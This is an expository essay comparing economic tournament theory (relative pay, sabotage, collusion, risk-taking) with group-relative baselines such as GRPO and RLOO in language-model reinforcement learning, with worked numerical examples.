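A firm that can measure output can use comparison better than one that can only rank it. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that relative evaluation is useful only for the information it extracts: "Competition per se is worthless." Green and Stokey describe his result that the group's average output can contain as much information about the shock as the separate outputs do. The firm then loses nothing by basing pay only on a worker's own output and the group average. Nalebuff and Stiglitz obtain the same result when the shock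 and the workers' own luck are both normal with known variances. They compare the firm to a teacher with a large class, who can tell from the average mark how hard the test was.

How much noise a comparison removes depends on the size of the common shock and the number of rivals. In this example, each worker's own luck has a variance of 1, and the common shock has a variance of either 4 or 0.25. The noise in the measure that determines Ana's pay is then as follows.

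| What the firm pays Ana for | Noise if the common variance is 4 | Noise if the common variance is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own output | 5 | 1.25 |
| Her output minus Ben's | 2 | 2 |
| Her output minus the best fraction of Ben's | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Her output minus the average of seven others | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The difference between two workers' outputs contains two separate draws of luck, so its variance is 2 regardless of the size of the shared shock. Subtracting Ben's output therefore removes a lot of noise when the shock is large but adds noise when it is small. The luck in the average output of seven workers has a variance of only 1/7, so subtracting that average reduces noise in both cases.

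The firm can also subtract only part of Ben's output. If it subtracts a fraction b, and the common shock has variance σ², the noise is

(1 − b)²σ² + 1 + b²

The first term is the noise left from the shock, and b² is the noise added by Ben's luck. Their sum is smallest at b = σ²/(σ² + 1), which is also the correlation between the two outputs when both work equally hard. This gives b = 0.8 for the large shock and 0.2 for the small one, and in each case the noise is lower than if the firm subtracted all or none of Ben's output. Ana's incentive stays the same because her own output still counts in full. A contest between two workers cannot make this adjustment, since rank always compares their full outputs. The adjustment matters less in larger groups. With seven other workers, the best fraction of their average output to subtract is 97% for the large shock and 64% for the small one. Subtracting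 these fractions instead of the whole average lowers the noise only slightly, to 1.14 and 1.09.

### Shocks that change the return to effort

Nalebuff and Stiglitz concentrate on a common shock that multiplies effort. Output is θμ + ε, where θ averages one and is the same for everyone. A popular new product, for example, makes every hour of selling more productive. Workers see θ before they decide how hard to work, but the firm never sees it. If workers are indifferent to risk, the condition for effort in a tournament becomes

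C′(μ) = θ · (W1 − W2) · g(0)

so the same prizes produce more effort when effort is worth more, as a firm that could see θ would want.

For example, suppose the cost of effort is μ²/2, the prize spread satisfies (W1 − W2) · g(0) = 1, and θ is 0.5 in bad quarters and 1.5 in good ones, which are equally common. Effort then equals θ and average output equals θ², which is 0.25 in a bad quarter and 2.25 in a good one. The overall average is 1.25, compared with 1 if θ were always 1. Net of the cost of effort, the gain is 0.625 instead of 0.5, so the variation makes workers better off. A piece rate of 1 would produce the same effort from workers who don't mind risk, but their expected pay would be nine times as high in good quarters as in bad ones, while the tournament's prizes are the same in every quarter. Workers who do mind risk also adjust their effort less under a piece rate, because extra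 money means less to them when times are good. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that with logarithmic utility and small shocks, these workers' effort under a piece rate hardly responds to θ at all.

The firm can reduce the risk further by declaring a winner only when one worker leads by a minimum margin, and otherwise paying both workers the average of the two prizes. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 5, a margin of 2 units turns 22% of contests into ties but weakens the incentive to work by only 4%. A slightly wider prize spread restores the lost incentive. Most of the narrow wins the margin cancels would have gone to the luckier worker. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that some positive margin improves on the simple contest whenever the distribution of luck is symmetric.

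### What cancels when a judge scores a group

In training, a prompt resembles a test of unknown difficulty, and the responses in a group resemble the papers of one class. The score of response k can be written as

r_k = quality_k + d + s + e_k

where d reflects the difficulty of the prompt, s the severity of the judge, and e_k any error that is specific to this response. Every response in the group shares d and s, so they disappear when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, or when the judge compares two responses directly. A strict judge and a lenient one then have the same effect on training, provided that the same judge scores the whole group. If different people score different responses, their severities differ and do not cancel.

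The errors e_k do not cancel either, and some are systematic. Reward models often favor longer responses or a particular style. Suppose a customer writes to a support service, and two of the policy's four replies answer at once while the other two first ask for a missing detail. All four are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.5 to any reply that answers at once. Subtracting the group average gives the immediate answers advantages of +0.25 and the others −0.25, so the policy learns to stop asking for missing details.

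Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, call this a problem of reward fairness. In a simplified model, they give the variance of a response's advantage in a group of N as

(σ²_inter + σ²_intra)(1 − 1/N)

where σ²_inter comes from the reward model's preference for some strategies over others, and σ²_intra from differences within a strategy. The last factor appears because each response's own score is part of the average. It approaches one as the group grows, so sampling more responses does not remove the bias. (For eight responses with a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.875, not 1.14 as in the table. Including a response's own score shrinks its advantage by an eighth, signal and noise alike.)

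Tong and colleagues address this with an instruction, used only during training, that tells the policy which strategy to use for all its responses to a prompt. The reward model's bonus or penalty for that strategy is then the same across the group, so subtracting the group baseline removes it. With GRPO, this raised Qwen3-8B's average over ten benchmarks from 28.1 to 33.5. Fairer comparison probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because PPO, whose baseline does not come from the group, also improved on all five tool-use tests when they added the instructions. The full method also included a bonus for varied output.

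Unlike a judge's severity, a judge's taste favors some responses over others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much noise taste can create in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They studied models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads, in which an average of 5.3 people reply to each request. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards the model's lists only for titles that this person named. It scores all eight lists in a group against the same person's titles, so the number of titles does not matter, but which titles they are does. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages.

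### Fewer samples instead of safer pay

Removing a common shock benefits a firm because workers dislike risk and demand higher pay for bearing it. Training a policy involves no such pay, but a good baseline still helps by making the individual updates less noisy without changing their average.

Consider a policy that gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often, and whose only parameter is the log-odds of the good answer. A generous judge scores the answers 11 and 10. REINFORCE multiplies the score by 0.5 after a good answer and by −0.5 after a bad one, so the update is either +5.5 or −5. The average update is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but each update is 5.25 away from that average. The developer would have to average about 440 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. If the developer first subtracts 10.5 from both scores, the update is +0.25 whichever answer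 the policy gives.

In practice the developer does not know the right number to subtract and estimates it from the other responses' scores. The figures for Ana and her rivals then carry over, at least if scores are nearly unrelated to the direction in which a response moves the parameters. With eight responses, RLOO replaces the variance of prompt difficulty with one seventh of the variance within the group. With only two, it subtracts the other response's score, which can add noise if the developer can already estimate the prompt's difficulty fairly well. If the error in that estimate has a variance of 0.25, using the estimate as the baseline gives a noise variance of 1.25, compared with 2 for the other response's score. Moving the estimate a fifth of the way toward the other response's score gives 1.2. This mixed baseline still does not depend on the response being scored, so it leaves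 the average update unchanged.

If noise reduction only saves samples, a less noisy method should reach about the same final quality sooner. The results of Li and colleagues roughly fit this prediction. Their method, which rewarded each list for titles that any of the repliers had named, matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step performance in 25% to 53% as many steps. When they trained both methods on the film data until neither improved, the two ended level at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, although the new method stayed slightly ahead at 4 billion. The test does not isolate noise reduction, because the new reward also changes the target by counting a title that one person named as much as a title that everyone named.

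### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which removes a different common factor. If a judge spreads scores widely on some prompts and narrowly on others, stretching all the scores in a group by the same factor, the division cancels the stretching just as subtraction cancels severity. But a narrow spread may also mean that the responses are about equally good, and the division rescales the scores the same way in either case.

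If four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages after division are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages, so a difference of 0.01, which may well be a judge's error, moves the policy as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. The minimum margin that Nalebuff and Stiglitz recommend has the opposite effect, because it gives no prize for a narrow win. Developers usually add a small constant to the divisor, but a typical value of 0.0001 barely changes the advantages in this example.

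The problem is worst for scores that can take many values. Li and colleagues calculate that if scores are only 0 or 1 and the group has eight responses, the divisor varies by a factor of no more than 1.51 among groups whose scores differ. If the score is the share of repliers who named a title, a title that one of 40 people named can earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one of their runs with such averaged scores, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model broke down after about 850 steps. A Qwen model trained with a control on list length did not break down, and dividing by the group's standard deviation improved its results. They therefore regard the fortyfold distortion as a worst case.

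With scores of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If one response in eight is right, its advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65. If four are right, the advantage of each correct response rises from 0.5 to 1. The average update therefore no longer follows the average score, and prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves gain weight relative to the rest. In a group of 100 with a single right answer, the division multiplies the advantages by about 10, compared with 2 in an evenly split group.

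Whether the extra weight is desirable may depend on whether the prompt is hard or easy. In *MASPO*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) regard large advantages for rare successes on hard prompts as valuable and reliable signals. They are wary of the equally large penalties for rare failures on easy prompts. Such a failure often shares most of its reasoning with the correct answers and goes wrong in one small step, so a heavy penalty may damage sound reasoning. Their method allows larger updates after the successes and restricts updates after the failures.

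### The error in groups with mixed results

When each response scores 0 or 1, a group's mean score equals, on average, the policy's true success rate p on the prompt. But groups in which every response passes or every response fails produce no update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines only the remaining groups. It compares a response's advantage in its group, r_k − mean(r), with r_k − p, the advantage it would have if the developer knew p.

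Suppose the success rate p is 0.1 and the group has eight responses. In 43% of groups, all eight fail and the algorithm learns nothing. Every mixed group contains at least one success, so its average is at least 0.125, already above the true rate. The average over all mixed groups is 0.176, so the advantages in these groups are too low by 0.076 on average. On an easy prompt with a success rate of 0.9, they are too high by the same amount. The error is zero at a success rate of one half, and near that point it shrinks quickly as the group grows. Yang and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this error. At a success rate of 0.1, a right answer should get a standardized advantage of 3, but in a mixed group of eight it can get at most 2.65.

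They conclude that group methods can learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones, but the error in mixed groups does not by itself establish this. In the example, a right answer gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9, but almost all of this shortfall comes from including the answer's own score in the average. That shrinks the average update by an eighth on every prompt, hard or easy, and RLOO avoids it by leaving the response's own score out. The remaining error is an excess penalty for wrong answers in mixed groups. Groups in which all eight answers fail offset it exactly, because their wrong answers get no penalty. For the simple policy with one parameter, subtracting the group average makes the average update in a mixed group about 8% smaller than subtracting the true success rate would. With RLOO, it is about 5% larger. Averaged over all groups and without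 division by the standard deviation, the update points in the right direction.

Replacing the uniform groups with groups from new prompts does not change this, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline has no error when all groups count. Their proposed method gives hard prompts more weight, and they report that it improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may come from the extra weight on hard prompts rather than from correcting an error.

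### What disappears with the common part

Four responses that score 9, 8, 8 and 7 have the same advantages as four that score −7, −8, −8 and −9. Subtracting the group mean removes the effects of the prompt's difficulty and the judge's severity, but also any evidence that the responses are all good or all bad.

This usually has little effect on the direction of learning, because a policy can only learn which responses to prefer. But a group in which every response fails still contains some information. If the developer knew that the policy succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time and used that as the baseline, eight wrong answers would each get an advantage of −0.1. The policy would become slightly less likely to repeat them and more likely to give answers not in the group, including the right one. A group baseline gives all eight an advantage of zero, just as it does when all eight are right.

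In *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2024) finds a similar loss among people and argues that the usual case for comparison fails when workers are motivated mainly by what future employers will think of their talent. If Ana and Ben are similarly talented, comparing them filters out their shared talent along with their shared luck, so neither can show that talent by working harder. Evaluating them as a team may motivate them more, because each one's reputation then improves when the other does well.

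The developer needs to know how capable a policy is, even though the policy has no reputation to build. If the judge gives absolute scores, the developer can record them before subtracting the average, but a change in that average may reflect harder prompts or a stricter judge as well as a change in the policy. If the judge only says which of two responses is better, the data leave out anything that would raise or lower both scores equally.

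## Theory of sabotage between contestants and between sampled responses

Comparison filters out shared luck because Ana's pay depends on Ben's output as well as her own. This also means she gains as much when Ben sells five fewer units as when she sells five more. Sabotage is an action that improves a contestant's rank by lowering a rival's measured output. In *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) give the example of John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s employed men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. Hiding useful information from a colleague can have the same effect and is harder to notice.

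### Why employers narrow the prize spread

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, began with personnel managers' common claim that similar pay reduces conflict among workers. He doubted that morale could explain this, since better workers may resent being paid like everyone else. He proposed instead that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a wide gap between winners' and losers' pay rewards uncooperative behavior.

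His model adds one choice to the Lazear–Rosen tournament. Each worker chooses effort μ and sabotage θ, and outputs are

q_A = μ_A − θ_B + ε_A

q_B = μ_B − θ_A + ε_B

Ana wins with probability G(μ_A + θ_A − μ_B − θ_B), so a unit of sabotage improves her chances exactly as much as a unit of effort. She increases each until its marginal cost equals the marginal gain. When the two workers are alike, this gives

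∂C/∂μ = ∂C/∂θ = (W1 − W2) · g(0)

A wider spread therefore produces more of both, but the firm only wants the effort.

In the earlier worked example, each unit of output was worth 10, luck had a standard deviation of 5, and a spread of 177 produced the efficient effort of 10. If sabotage is possible and costs 2θ², in addition to the effort cost of μ²/2, the same spread leads each worker to choose an effort of 10 and a sabotage of 2.5. Output is then 7.5, and each worker nets 12.5 on average after both costs, compared with 50 without sabotage. The firm's best response is to cut the spread to 106. This lowers effort to 6, sabotage to 1.5 and output to 4.5, but each worker nets 22.5 because costs fall by more than the value of the lost output.

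Compression can even raise output if sabotage responds to the spread more strongly than effort does. Suppose the marginal cost of sabotage starts at 8, perhaps because a saboteur risks being caught, and rises by 0.8 with each unit. A spread of 177 again produces an effort of 10 and a sabotage of 2.5. Cutting the spread to 142 reduces effort to 8 but ends sabotage, so output rises from 7.5 to 8.

In both examples, sabotage leaves effort unchanged at a given spread. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, analyzes a case in which sabotage reduces effort, because a worker's cost depends only on the sum of the two. This sum equals the effort that workers would have made without sabotage. Each unit of sabotage therefore reduces the firm's output by two units, one that the victim loses and one that the saboteur doesn't produce.

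A piece rate gives Ana no reason to harm Ben, so in these examples it would restore the full 50. Sabotage therefore counts against tournaments, and a firm needs an offsetting reason to use one, such as a large common shock or output that is hard to measure. An intermediate scheme pays Ana for her output minus a fraction b of Ben's, so lowering his output by a unit earns her only b times as much as raising her own by a unit. When the common shock is small, the fraction that removes the most noise is also small, so the temptation to sabotage is weak.

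Sabotage also depends on personality. Lazear called aggressive workers hawks and cooperative ones doves. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate his model with hawks who find sabotage easier than work. Two such hawks destroy more than they produce at any prize spread. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi conclude that the firm should compress pay, but under this assumption it would do better to hold no contest.

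According to Amegashie, Lazear expected hawks to fill the top ranks wherever promotion depends on beating others, and suggested paying senior managers for individual results instead. This conflicts with Lazear and Rosen's argument eight years earlier that executives should compete because their individual output is hard to measure.

### Whom contestants sabotage

In a two-person contest, each contestant has only one possible victim, but when there are three or more, a saboteur usually gains most by attacking the strongest. If Ben expects Carla to outsell everyone else, he must beat her to win, so lowering Ana's sales does nothing for him. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe several harmful effects. Able people may stay out of the contest, and if it has several rounds, contestants may hold back early to avoid becoming the leader whom everyone attacks. In one model, contestants even damage their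 own output, because being sabotaged is painful as well as expensive.

The strongest contestant is not always the target. In a knockout contest, the best player may help the weaker player in the other semifinal, hoping for an easy final. In a contest between teams, attacking the other side's weakest member can help if that team relies on every member's contribution and extra effort has diminishing returns. If the firm gives the same prize to everyone except the person who comes last, contestants attack the weak, because each only needs one other person to do worse. Able workers are then willing to take part, which is a second advantage of penalizing last place. Nalebuff and Stiglitz favored such a penalty because it discourages giving up.

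The number of rivals also affects how much a contestant gains from sabotage. Suppose that N equally good contestants compete for one prize, and that gaining or losing a unit of output changes a contestant's chance of winning by x. If Ana takes a unit from Ben, his lost chance of x is shared equally among the other N − 1 contestants, so Ana gains only x/(N − 1). With two contestants, removing a unit of a rival's output is worth as much as producing an extra unit, but with eight it is worth a seventh as much. Konrad, who first described this effect, compared sabotage to a public good, because the saboteur bears the burden and every contestant except the victim benefits. The effect disappears if one action harms all the rivals at once, as when someone corrupts a shared database but keeps a private copy.

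Most of the remedies in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey either reduce the benefit of sabotage or make it harder or riskier. Besides narrowing the prize spread and adding contestants, a firm can consider outside candidates, whom employees cannot sabotage. It can punish saboteurs and give their prizes to others, so that anyone who sabotages also risks missing out on a prize forfeited by someone else. It can hide the standings between rounds, so that nobody knows whom to attack. It can also keep rivals apart, as in Lazear's example of AT&T. Before its break-up, AT&T usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries instead of from its head office, where candidates could more easily harm one another.

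Some remedies for sabotage can also encourage it. If contestants can see who sabotaged whom, fear of retaliation deters sabotage, but retaliation can escalate. Making a contest closer with handicaps strengthens the incentive to work, as Lazear and Rosen showed, but it also makes sabotage more worthwhile.

### Collusion

Sabotage makes contestants compete too hard for the firm's good, but they can also hurt the firm by colluding to compete less. In the worked example without sabotage, Ana and Ben each make an effort of 10 and net 50. If both agree to make no effort, each still wins half the time and nets the average prize of 100 on average, while the firm pays out 200 and gets nothing in return.

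The agreement is fragile because Ana gains by breaking it if Ben keeps to it. Her best effort is then about 6.5, which wins 82% of the time and nets her about 136, leaving Ben with about 43. Colluding contestants therefore need some way to detect and punish cheating, which is easier when a few people meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. But those conditions also let contestants retaliate against saboteurs, so a firm that makes its contest more transparent to stop sabotage may make collusion easier. Adding contestants probably helps prevent both sabotage and collusion. A piece rate removes the motive for collusion too, because Ana's pay no longer depends on whether Ben works.

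A policy benefits from slackening only if training includes a KL penalty, which the policy would avoid by staying at the reference model. But the usual update treats the opponent as fixed, so it follows Ana's gain from breaking the agreement. A method that maximized both sides' joint payoff would behave differently, so the outcome depends on how much weight training gives to other responses' rewards.

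### How one response can harm another

A policy samples each response in a group separately, so no response depends on what another contains. If the judge also scores each response separately, one response cannot lower another's score, although it does affect the group average.

When a judge reads two responses together, the contents of one may affect its opinion of the other. This influence can be useful, as when a correct answer reveals an error in the other that the judge would otherwise have missed. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about elections, where exposing an opponent's lie is formally sabotage but helps the voters. The influence is harmful when a response undeservedly lowers the judge's opinion of its rival. If the judge scores each answer separately, a developer can check for influence by changing one answer and seeing whether the other's score moves. This check alone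 doesn't show whether the influence was useful or harmful.

The policy cannot see the rival response, so if a response can influence how the judge sees its rival, training could reward that influence only through features that work against a typical rival. Scoring each response alone removes this influence, much as AT&T kept its candidates apart, but the judge then no longer assesses both responses in one sitting by the same standard.

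**A reward that depends on the whole group** lets one response lower another's reward even if the judge makes no mistakes. Developers use such rewards to keep a policy from giving the same answer every time. They may add a bonus for differing from the other responses, subtract points for repeating them, or score the group as a set. A response that repeats another's answer then lowers both responses' rewards.

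### The weight on other responses' rewards

Gao and colleagues show how training treats this effect. They assume that a response's reward may depend on its groupmates but not on their order. For a response y in a group of K, they define its own value and its externality as

own(y) = E[r_1 | y_1 = y]

ext(y) = E[r_2 + … + r_K | y_1 = y]

The first is the response's own expected reward, and the second is the total expected reward of the other responses in its group when it is present. We write s(y) for ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely.

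Without a group baseline, the update for one response is r_1 · s(y_1). For a given y_1, the average of r_1 is own(y_1), so the average update is E[own(y) · s(y)], which does not depend on the externality.

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the groupmates, (r_2 + … + r_K)/(K − 1). For a given y_1, this averages ext(y_1)/(K − 1), so the average update becomes

E[(own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) · s(y)]

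GRPO without division by the standard deviation moves the policy in the same direction.

Suppose instead that the developer wants to maximize the group's total reward. Each response should then get credit for the whole total, r_1 + … + r_K, whose average for a given y_1 is own(y_1) + ext(y_1). All three cases therefore fit one formula:

E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · s(y)]

with α = −1/(K − 1) for GRPO and RLOO, 0 with no group baseline, and +1 for the true gradient of the group's total reward.

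If the judge scores each response separately, the externality is the same for every y, so it drops out like any constant baseline and all three values of α give the same update. If rewards depend on the group, GRPO and RLOO count the externality with the wrong sign. They favor a response that lowers its groupmates' rewards, by 1/(K − 1) for each point the groupmates lose. Sabotage falls short of effort by the same factor in a contest between K equal workers. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to natural selection in a small population, where an animal can gain by harming its few competitors.

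This can happen even if no response is chosen to hurt a rival. With a diversity bonus, the policy's most common answer is the one that most often removes the bonus from other responses in its group, because they are most likely to contain the same answer. The negative weight therefore favors answers that are already common.

The employer's main remedy does not work here. Shrinking all the advantages, the counterpart of a narrower prize spread, makes the steps smaller but leaves their direction unchanged. (If there is a KL penalty, it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.)

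### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of two responses, both of quality q = 0.8, and a reward of q(1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical answers earn 0.8 each. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so GRPO, which subtracts their average, gives both responses an advantage of zero and cannot distinguish a varied pair from a repeated one.

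Suppose the policy gives one of these answers 90% of the time and the other 10%. The group's expected total is 1.92 when a given response is the common answer and 4.48 when it is the rare one, so the true gradient moves probability strongly toward the rare answer, while GRPO leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If the answers differ in quality, the bonus makes matters worse. The first response's advantage is then

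A_1 = ½ · (q_1 − q_2) · (1 + 2d)

With qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.05 when d is 0 and 0.15 when d is 1, so the bonus meant to protect variety triples the push toward the better answer. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because in a group of two it keeps only the sign of the difference.

Larger groups preserve part of the bonus. Consider an ordinary pairwise bonus, which pays each response for its average difference from its groupmates and counts the difference between any two responses equally for both. A response that is unusual by some amount raises its own bonus by that amount. It also raises the total of its groupmates' bonuses by the same amount, because it makes up 1/(K − 1) of the average for each of K − 1 groupmates. The true gradient counts both effects, for a weight of 2, while the general formula gives 1 + α. GRPO therefore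 keeps a share of

(1 + α)/2 = (K − 2)/(2(K − 1))

The table gives this share for several group sizes. It also shows where training would end, according to Gao and colleagues' formulas, for a policy that chooses among four answers with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each sampled answer gets a bonus equal to the fraction of the other answers in its group that differ from it.

| Update | α | Share of the bonus | Final probabilities of the four answers |
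|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | −1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 |
| No group baseline | 0 | 1/2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Gradient of the group total | +1 | 1 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.14, 0.04 |

The share stays below one half for any group size. Adding contestants makes sabotage unprofitable among workers, but here it only brings α closer to zero. The update would still ignore the positive effect on the groupmates, which accounts for half of the bonus.

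Multiplying a symmetric bonus of this kind by 3 in groups of four, or by 7/3 in groups of eight, gives exactly the right average update. No multiple works in groups of two. Scaling the bonus also fails in general if the reward multiplies difference by quality, as in the two-answer example, because the same difference then adds unequal amounts to the two responses' rewards. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, even the best multiple reached on average only 11% of the attainable group objective with two responses, compared with 89% with four and 96% with eight.

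Larger groups do not always help, either. Gao and colleagues calculated where GRPO would end up under six group rewards taken from or modeled on recent methods. When the reward multiplied correctness by the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO reached 67% of the attainable objective with two responses but only 44% with eight, because it settled on a single correct strategy. At the other extreme, when the responses that solved a problem split one unit of credit, GRPO reached the full attainable objective at every group size.

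### Rewards with a fixed total

Win rates are a special case, because each comparison awards exactly one win. The externality of a response is then a constant minus its own value, and the general formula becomes

own(y) + α · ext(y) = (1 − α) · own(y) + constant

For the group total, α is 1 and nothing remains, so a pure win rate has no team objective to train on. For GRPO, the factor is K/(K − 1), the overweighting of win rates mentioned earlier. When the reward is a win rate alone, this factor changes only the step size. GRPO still favors responses that lower their groupmates' rewards, but a response can do so only by winning more comparisons, which is harmless as long as the judge's verdicts reflect quality.

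Maximizing the group total would produce collusion. If the objective combined a win rate with a KL penalty, the total win rate would be constant and only the penalty would affect the optimum, so the policy would return to the reference model. Similarly, Ana and Ben agree not to work because the prizes have a fixed total and they can jointly gain only by saving effort.

Some rewards are the same for every response in the group, such as a point for each if at least one solves the problem. All the advantages are then zero, so GRPO learns nothing from these rewards.

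### Crediting a response with what it adds

To follow the group total, a developer could give every response the whole group's reward, but this would be noisy. Gao and colleagues' method, Team-GRPO, adds a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged. Let R(G) be the total reward of the group G, and let R(G without y_k) be the total that the other responses would earn if they were the whole group. The advantage of response k is

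A_k = R(G) − (K/(K − 1)) · R(G without y_k)

The second term is the baseline, which does not depend on y_k. The factor K/(K − 1) scales the total reward of the group without y_k up to the size of the full group. The advantage equals K times the change in the group's average reward when y_k joins. A sales manager would apply the same principle by paying Ana for what the branch would lose without her. If the judge scores responses separately, the formula reduces to RLOO.

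For example, suppose that three responses of quality 0.8 consist of two copies of answer A and one of answer B, and that each earns 0.8(1 + 2D), where D is its average difference from the other two. The copies of A earn 1.6 each and B earns 2.4, for a total of 5.6. Without B, the two copies would earn a total of 1.6, so B's advantage is 5.6 − 1.5 · 1.6 = 3.2. Without one copy of A, the remaining pair would earn 4.8, so each copy's advantage is 5.6 − 1.5 · 4.8 = −1.6. RLOO gives 0.8 to B and −0.4 to each copy. Since all three answers are equally good, these advantages come only from the diversity bonus, and RLOO's are a quarter as large, as the formula for K = 3 predicts.

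When the reward uses differences between pairs of responses, the developer already has every number the calculation needs, but if a judge scores the group as a set, the calculation requires K more judge calls per group. In a group of two, removing one response leaves no response to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues estimate the baseline from the remaining response and from other prompts in the batch.

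The correction makes updates noisier. At one randomly chosen policy, Gao and colleagues calculated that Team-GRPO's variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO in groups of four or more, and over five times in groups of three. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

One could object to using the group total as the target, since a developer may not care about it. Gao and colleagues reply that their criticism of GRPO does not depend on that choice. A developer might want to credit a response with its full effect on the group (α = 1), or only with its own reward while its groupmates stay fixed (α = 0). They see no reason for a negative α, which rewards a response for lowering its groupmates' rewards, yet GRPO's α is negative at every group size. They also give an unbiased estimator for α = 0, whose baseline is the average of the groupmates' rewards computed as if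 the response were absent. They note that the diversity methods they examine are designed to improve the whole set of answers, and that the methods' developers evaluate them that way.

This reply is convincing for diversity bonuses. With two responses, a symmetric bonus has no effect under GRPO, though it would under either of the other weights. The reply is less general than it sounds, because a response can only raise its win rate at its groupmates' expense, and a developer who uses win rates has accepted that. A developer who will show users a single answer may also prefer the policy that GRPO reaches, since in training experiments Team-GRPO increased variety but somewhat lowered the quality of individual answers. But such a developer has no use for a diversity bonus and could leave it out.

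## Theory of risk-taking under rank rewards

Ana and Ben would both gain by agreeing to work less, but either could gain more by breaking the agreement. If they can choose how much luck affects their results, they may be able to work less without an agreement. Ana could take more risk by spending the quarter pursuing one large client instead of fifty small ones. Risk-taking here means choosing a wider spread of possible outcomes, whether or not the average changes.

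### How risk replaces effort

*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) studies equal contestants who first choose how risky their output will be and then, knowing each other's choice, how hard to work. In the earlier worked example, a prize spread of 177 and luck with a standard deviation of 5 led each worker to exert effort of 10. Suppose each worker can now double that standard deviation at no cost.

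| Who takes the risk | Effort of each worker | Average net gain of each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 50 |
| One of them | 6.3 | 80 |
| Both | 5 | 87.5 |

Each worker does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does. The whole gain comes from saved effort, because more luck weakens the incentive to work when the prize spread stays the same. Risk doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, since equal workers make equal efforts and win half the time in every row. The firm still pays out 200 but gets output worth 100 instead of 200. If the workers can add unlimited luck, their effort falls to zero.

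Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compares this to an implicit collusion. It is easier to sustain than an agreement to slack off, because once both workers have chosen high risk, neither has much reason to work. But it depends on the workers choosing risk before effort. If they chose risk and effort at the same time, Ana's choice of risk could not lead Ben to work less, and neither shared level of risk would be stable in this example. Ana would gain by switching to high risk and working less if both were at low risk, and she would gain slightly by switching to low risk and working more if both were at high risk.

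To remedy this, Hvide proposes rewarding the most moderate output instead of the highest. Suppose the prize goes to whoever comes closer to a target, and both workers' outputs average that target. If Ana's luck has a standard deviation of 5 and Ben's has one of 10, Ana wins 70% of the time, because a very high output misses the target as badly as a very low one. The firm has to set the target somewhat above the effort it wants, since a worker whose average is already on target gains nothing by working harder.

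### Favorites and underdogs

When one contestant is stronger, risk also changes who is likely to win. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, give one worker a fixed lead a, so that output is ability plus effort plus luck. If s is the standard deviation of the difference in luck, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution, the favorite wins with probability Φ(a/s). With the cost of effort from the worked example, both workers make the effort

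μ = (W1 − W2) · φ(a/s)/s

More luck always lowers the favorite's chance of winning and raises the underdog's, which Kräkel and Sliwka call the likelihood effect. The effort effect can be positive or negative, because the formula for μ peaks where s equals a. Between near equals, more luck reduces effort, as in Hvide's model. When the lead is large compared with the luck, both workers put in little effort because the result is hardly in doubt. More luck then makes the result less certain, so both work harder.

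The next table applies this to the worked example, again letting each worker choose a standard deviation of 5 or 10. It gives the average net gain of the favorite and of the underdog.

| Who takes the risk | Lead of 3 units | Lead of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87 and 29 | 168 and 19 |
| Either one alone | 100 and 63 | 147 and 35 |
| Both | 103 and 73 | 139 and 46 |

With a lead of 10, the favorite plays safe and the underdog gambles, as people usually expect of a team that is behind near the end of a match. With a lead of 3, the favorite gambles too, because it gains more from reducing its effort than it loses from a lower chance of winning.

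Kräkel and Sliwka also find that the favorite and the underdog both choose low risk when the lead is large enough that higher risk would make them work harder, and the prizes are so large that both care mainly about avoiding that extra work. This case may be rarer than their result suggests. With a lead of 15 in the worked example, the underdog would prefer low risk only if the prize spread exceeded about 830. At that spread, the underdog would do far better to work very hard and overtake the favorite, so the efforts in the formula would no longer be an equilibrium.

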